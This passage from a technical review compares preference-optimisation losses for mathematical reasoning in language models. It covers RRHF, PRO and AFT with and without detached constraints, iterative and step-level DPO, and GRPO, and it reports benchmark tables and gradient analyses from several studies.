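| AFT, boundary constraint | 26.08 | 28.97 | 29.05 | 35.48 | 29.90 |

Every model did worse with RRHF or PRO than with plain SFT. Although RRHF had matched PPO on dialogue, the model trained with it solved fewer than half as many problems as the SFT model.

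To find the cause, Wang and colleagues added a detached constraint to RRHF and PRO, so that neither could directly lower the score of a worse solution. They measured ranking accuracy on new solutions to the training problems and the model's perplexity on the correct ones. The table gives results for LLaMA-7B, which after plain SFT solved 20.82 per cent of the test problems, with a ranking accuracy of 68.72 per cent and a perplexity of 1.60. The constrained AFT row uses the boundary constraint.

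| Loss | Constraint | Problems solved | Ranking accuracy | Perplexity of right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | No | 7.51 | 87.44 | 1.80 |
| RRHF | Yes | 25.53 | 79.89 | 1.35 |
| PRO | No | 18.73 | 86.58 | 2.34 |
| PRO | Yes | 25.82 | 80.34 | 1.45 |
| AFT | No | 7.03 | 88.89 | 7.81 |
| AFT | Yes | 26.08 | 81.36 | 1.37 |

Models trained with the three unconstrained losses ranked solutions most accurately but solved fewer problems than the plain SFT model. Adding the constraint to RRHF lowered its ranking accuracy by 7.6 points but more than tripled the number of problems it solved. The correlation across the four SFT models had suggested that models that rank better also solve more problems. However, a model can improve its ranking by making bad solutions very unlikely, without getting better at writing good ones.

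Most of AFT's gain over plain SFT came from raising the probability of correct solutions. SFT on correct samples, which does not directly lower the probability of any solution, accounts for 4.2 of the 5.1 points on average. RRHF with the detached constraint is nearly equivalent to this. Its loss raises each response's score once for every worse response that the model scores higher, so it amounts to SFT on several good responses, with more weight on those the model underrates.

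Perplexity is only a partial measure of the damage. It was higher after PRO than after RRHF, although RRHF did far more harm. A model can still assign fairly high probability to correct solutions when a few bad tokens have become likely enough to spoil most of its output. In one example, AFT without a constraint produced a string of meaningless repeated fractions.

### Weaker remedies

Reducing the weight of the ranking loss to a tenth of its usual value improved RRHF, but LLaMA-7B still solved only 18.75 per cent of the problems, fewer than with plain SFT. Accuracy fell steadily as the weight increased, reaching 7.51 per cent at full weight. Yuan and colleagues had used full weight successfully on dialogue, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the best weight depends on the task. Part of the difference may also come from whether the code sums or averages the SFT loss over tokens.

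Protecting only the lowest-ranked solutions from the downward push gave 12.57 per cent, while protecting every solution whenever it was the worse of a pair gave 25.68 per cent. Solutions in the middle of the list therefore need protection too.

PRO's temperature, which scales the push by the reward gap, considerably limited the damage. PRO solved 18.73 per cent of problems with the temperature and 7.18 per cent without it. With the detached constraint added, the temperature made almost no difference (25.84 per cent with it and 25.43 without), which suggests that it had mainly been a partial substitute for a constraint.

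### What the study claims about DPO

DPO is missing from these tables. Wang and colleagues discuss it in Appendix D but did not run it, because no official code was public for its ranked-list version. They derive the gradient and show that DPO lowers the probability of the worse response in every pair, as RRHF does. They say Rafailov and colleagues encountered the resulting damage and reduced it with a small $\beta$ such as 0.1, which also weakens the training signal that favours the better response. Since a smaller weight was not enough for RRHF, they expect it may not be enough for DPO.

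The comparison with RRHF is loose, because the appendix writes DPO with length-normalised scores and the original uses summed ones. Suppose the gap between two reference-relative scores grows by 0.3 per token over responses of 100 tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when scores are summed, which makes the gap 30, but only to 0.49 in the appendix's version. The gradient from a pair therefore becomes small much sooner in the original DPO than this analysis implies, and whether DPO damages reasoning was still an open question in 2023.

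### Iterative DPO on checked answers

A year later, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on checked answers with Llama-2-70B-Chat. For GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and a program sorted them into right and wrong and formed ten pairs per problem, about 55,000 to 60,000 in all. If no sampled solution was right, the human-written one stood in. The loss is

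$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

which is DPO plus a length-normalised SFT term on the right solution, with $\alpha = 1$. The trained model then writes new solutions and becomes the reference model for the next round.

For a 200-token solution and $\beta = 0.1$, the SFT term's gradient with respect to each token's log-probability initially has magnitude 0.005, compared with 0.05 for DPO. DPO's gradient shrinks as the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected solutions widens, while the SFT term's stays constant, so the SFT term becomes stronger once the gap has grown by about 29.

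The researchers also tested the model on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly in a single attempt.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on right solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO after SFT on right solutions | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
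| DPO with SFT term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with SFT term, two rounds | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| DPO with SFT term, three rounds | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Plain DPO did worse than imitation on both mathematics datasets and gained nothing on MATH, which supports Wang and colleagues' concern about DPO. On GSM8K, the log-probability of correct solutions fell during plain DPO, a case of likelihood displacement, but rose when the SFT term was included. Running SFT before DPO did not help, so the term has to be applied during DPO training.

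*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains the SFT term differently, suggesting that a correct solution may be so unlike the model's own writing that making it more probable teaches the model little. That doesn't fit this experiment well, since nearly all the correct solutions were sampled from the model itself.

Pang and colleagues gained much more from wrong solutions than Wang and colleagues did. One round of DPO with the SFT term beat SFT on right solutions by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.9 on MATH. They found that SFT on right solutions raised the probability of wrong ones nearly as much, presumably because the two share so much text and only a loss that compares them can separate their probabilities. In these studies, lowering the probability of wrong solutions without restraint did harm. The gain from a restrained version seems to vary with the model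 and the data, and these two experiments differ in model size, number of samples and loss.

A second round of training with new samples reached 78.0 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 74.8 per cent for a single round with twice as many pairs. Later gains were smaller, with a fourth round adding only 0.5 points. The model also gave fewer wrong answers as it improved, which left fewer pairs to train on. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third, even though the researchers had raised the sampling temperature to get more varied attempts.

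Pang and colleagues caution that the SFT term may be unnecessary when the pairs come from another source, and that the recipe needs problems whose answers a program can check.

### Pairs of single steps

A label on a whole solution doesn't show where the reasoning failed, so Step-DPO (2024) compares single steps. Both candidates continue from the same correct beginning, but one takes a sound next step and the other makes a mistake. The shared beginning is part of the prompt, so the loss doesn't penalise it.

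*MDPO* (2025) reports small gains from Step-DPO on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On MATH, the model scored 54.2 per cent before training, 54.6 after DPO and 55.1 after Step-DPO. On GSM-HARD, a harder set of word problems, the scores were 42.1, 42.6 and 42.9. MDPO combines pairs of whole solutions, single inferences and single steps. Adding these in turn raised accuracy on GSM8K from 81.7 per cent to 82.5, 83.2 and 83.4, and the last increase is about three more correct answers out of 1,300 problems.

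Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved as many GSM8K problems before preference training as Llama-2-70B-Chat did after four rounds of it. Offline DPO has less room to improve a model that starts this strong, though the choice of loss can still matter on harder tests. *BPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports average scores over five competition-level benchmarks of 41.0 per cent for DPO, 43.6 for another variant called Cal-DPO and 46.7 for its own method. BPO's widest lead over DPO was on the 2024 AIME contest, where the BPO model solved nine of the 30 problems (30.0 per cent) and the DPO model solved two (6.7 per cent).

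### How GRPO works

The main alternative to DPO on checkable problems is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a form of PPO without the value model. The policy writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution receives a reward $r_i$, here 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Its advantage is the reward compared with the rest of the group:

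$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution in proportion to the solution's advantage, $A_i$. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 2.65 and the others each get −0.38. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

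The full objective, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets it out, keeps PPO's clipping and the KL penalty:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

$G$ is the number of solutions in the group, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy of the policy that generated them. Clipping removes any incentive to change a solution's probability by more than a factor of about $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in one update.

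*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers usually sample many more solutions per prompt than with PPO, because a solution's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other solutions to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per prompt.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

GRPO and DPO look very different but push on the model in similar ways. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that if a group of $K$ solutions contains $m$ right and $n$ wrong ones, the GRPO update is

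$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where each $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the right or the wrong solutions. DPO's gradient has the same form for one pair, with a different positive weight in front. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, and it leaves out the KL penalty.

GRPO's weight depends only on how many solutions are correct and is largest when half of them are, while DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the model separates the two responses.

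GRPO also differs in that it trains on solutions the model has just written. It lowers the probability of the wrong ones, and once a type of mistake stops appearing in the samples, training stops pushing it down. RRHF and ordinary DPO train on stored solutions, so they can keep lowering the probability of wrong ones after the model has stopped writing anything similar. This is probably a large part of why GRPO can penalise wrong solutions as strongly as it rewards right ones without the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw.

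### DPO and GRPO compared directly

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the difference comes from the loss and how much from fresh samples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with answers. For DPO, they paired one random right solution with one random wrong one and skipped any problem without both. They varied the number of training steps between refreshes of the copy of the model that generates the solutions. Offline DPO never refreshes this copy, while fully online DPO and GRPO refresh it at every step.

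The table gives accuracy in per cent. Math500 is a subset of MATH, and AMC23 comes from a school competition.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

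The standard errors are a little over one point on Math500 and about five on AMC23, so the last four rows are effectively tied. Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the gain on Math500. In this experiment, using fresh solutions mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, and refreshing them every 100 steps was enough.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding an SFT term to online DPO, as Pang and colleagues had done for their iterative version. It didn't help, which they attribute to correct solutions losing little probability in their runs. Results also changed little when they trained on every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution instead of one random pair, or when they added the GRPO loss to DPO.

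Online DPO training often diverged suddenly. The researchers reduced this by raising epsilon in the Adam optimiser, which prevents large updates when the gradient is close to zero. If they kept the original reference model instead of updating it along with the copy of the model used for sampling, the solutions could become very short and the reward fell. All the online methods, including GRPO, also made the model much more certain of each next token, which reduces the variety of samples available for later training. The researchers' attempts to prevent this in DPO did not work reliably.

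The study covers a single 8-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about much larger models or models that write very long chains of reasoning.

An older experiment in *DeepSeekMath* also suggests that training against wrong solutions helps when the samples come from the current model. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, SFT on correct solutions from the current model performed about as well early in training as SFT on correct solutions from the starting model, and clearly better later. GRPO outperformed both. Unlike SFT, it also lowers the probability of wrong solutions and weights each solution by its reward.

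### What the training changes

After GRPO, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model did better when it answered by majority vote over several attempts, but the share of problems it solved in at least one attempt did not grow. *DeepSeekMath* interprets this as GRPO making correct solutions more likely among those the model already writes, without adding to its basic abilities, and links it to the poor ranking that Wang and colleagues found after SFT. On this view, reinforcement learning on checked answers has much the same effect as a ranking loss.

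*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) supports this view. GRPO mainly reduced errors in elementary arithmetic and logic and did not improve the model's understanding of high-school mathematics. When the researchers trained separate models on seven branches of mathematics, all seven improved by similar amounts on number theory.

Distillation from a stronger model can teach a model what it doesn't discover by sampling its own answers. In *SRPO* (2026), a model that initially scored 52.4 per cent on a 500-problem MATH test reached 65.8 per cent with PPO, 72.2 with GRPO and 78.6 with distillation from the larger Qwen3-32B. Distillation used about a ninth of GRPO's computation. This comparison doesn't include DPO. Hindsight self-distillation, which has no larger teacher, has had mixed results against GRPO.

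### Where ranking losses and DPO are still used

In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) report that RLHF remains the dominant way to teach a model to follow human preferences, and that DPO is a simpler way to do it. They also report that reinforcement learning with checked answers brings large gains in step-by-step reasoning. The methods used for these two purposes overlap, since DeepSeek also used GRPO with human preferences in training DeepSeek-V3.

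Developers of reasoning models often use DPO as a stage before reinforcement learning. Microsoft trained Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, a small mathematics model, with distillation, then DPO on selected pairs, then reinforcement learning. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) explains that a fixed dataset limits what DPO can teach. It also reports that GRPO training on small models became unstable when solutions varied widely in length, and that groups with identical rewards gave no training signal.

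*AMIR-GRPO* (2026) adds a DPO-style preference signal to GRPO, but Lanchantin and colleagues found no gain from their own combination of DPO and GRPO. None of these direct comparisons with GRPO includes RRHF, PRO or AFT.

DPO still has a practical advantage when solutions take a long time to generate. It trains on two solutions per problem instead of a whole group, which saves memory, and it tolerates samples generated some training steps earlier. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest using it for agents, because training can continue while the agents finish long tasks. The training data still needs to include problems with checkable answers if the model is to keep its mathematical ability. When they used online DPO to train a model only on chat prompts, with a reward model, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3 per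 cent, close to the 58.7 per cent from mathematics alone.
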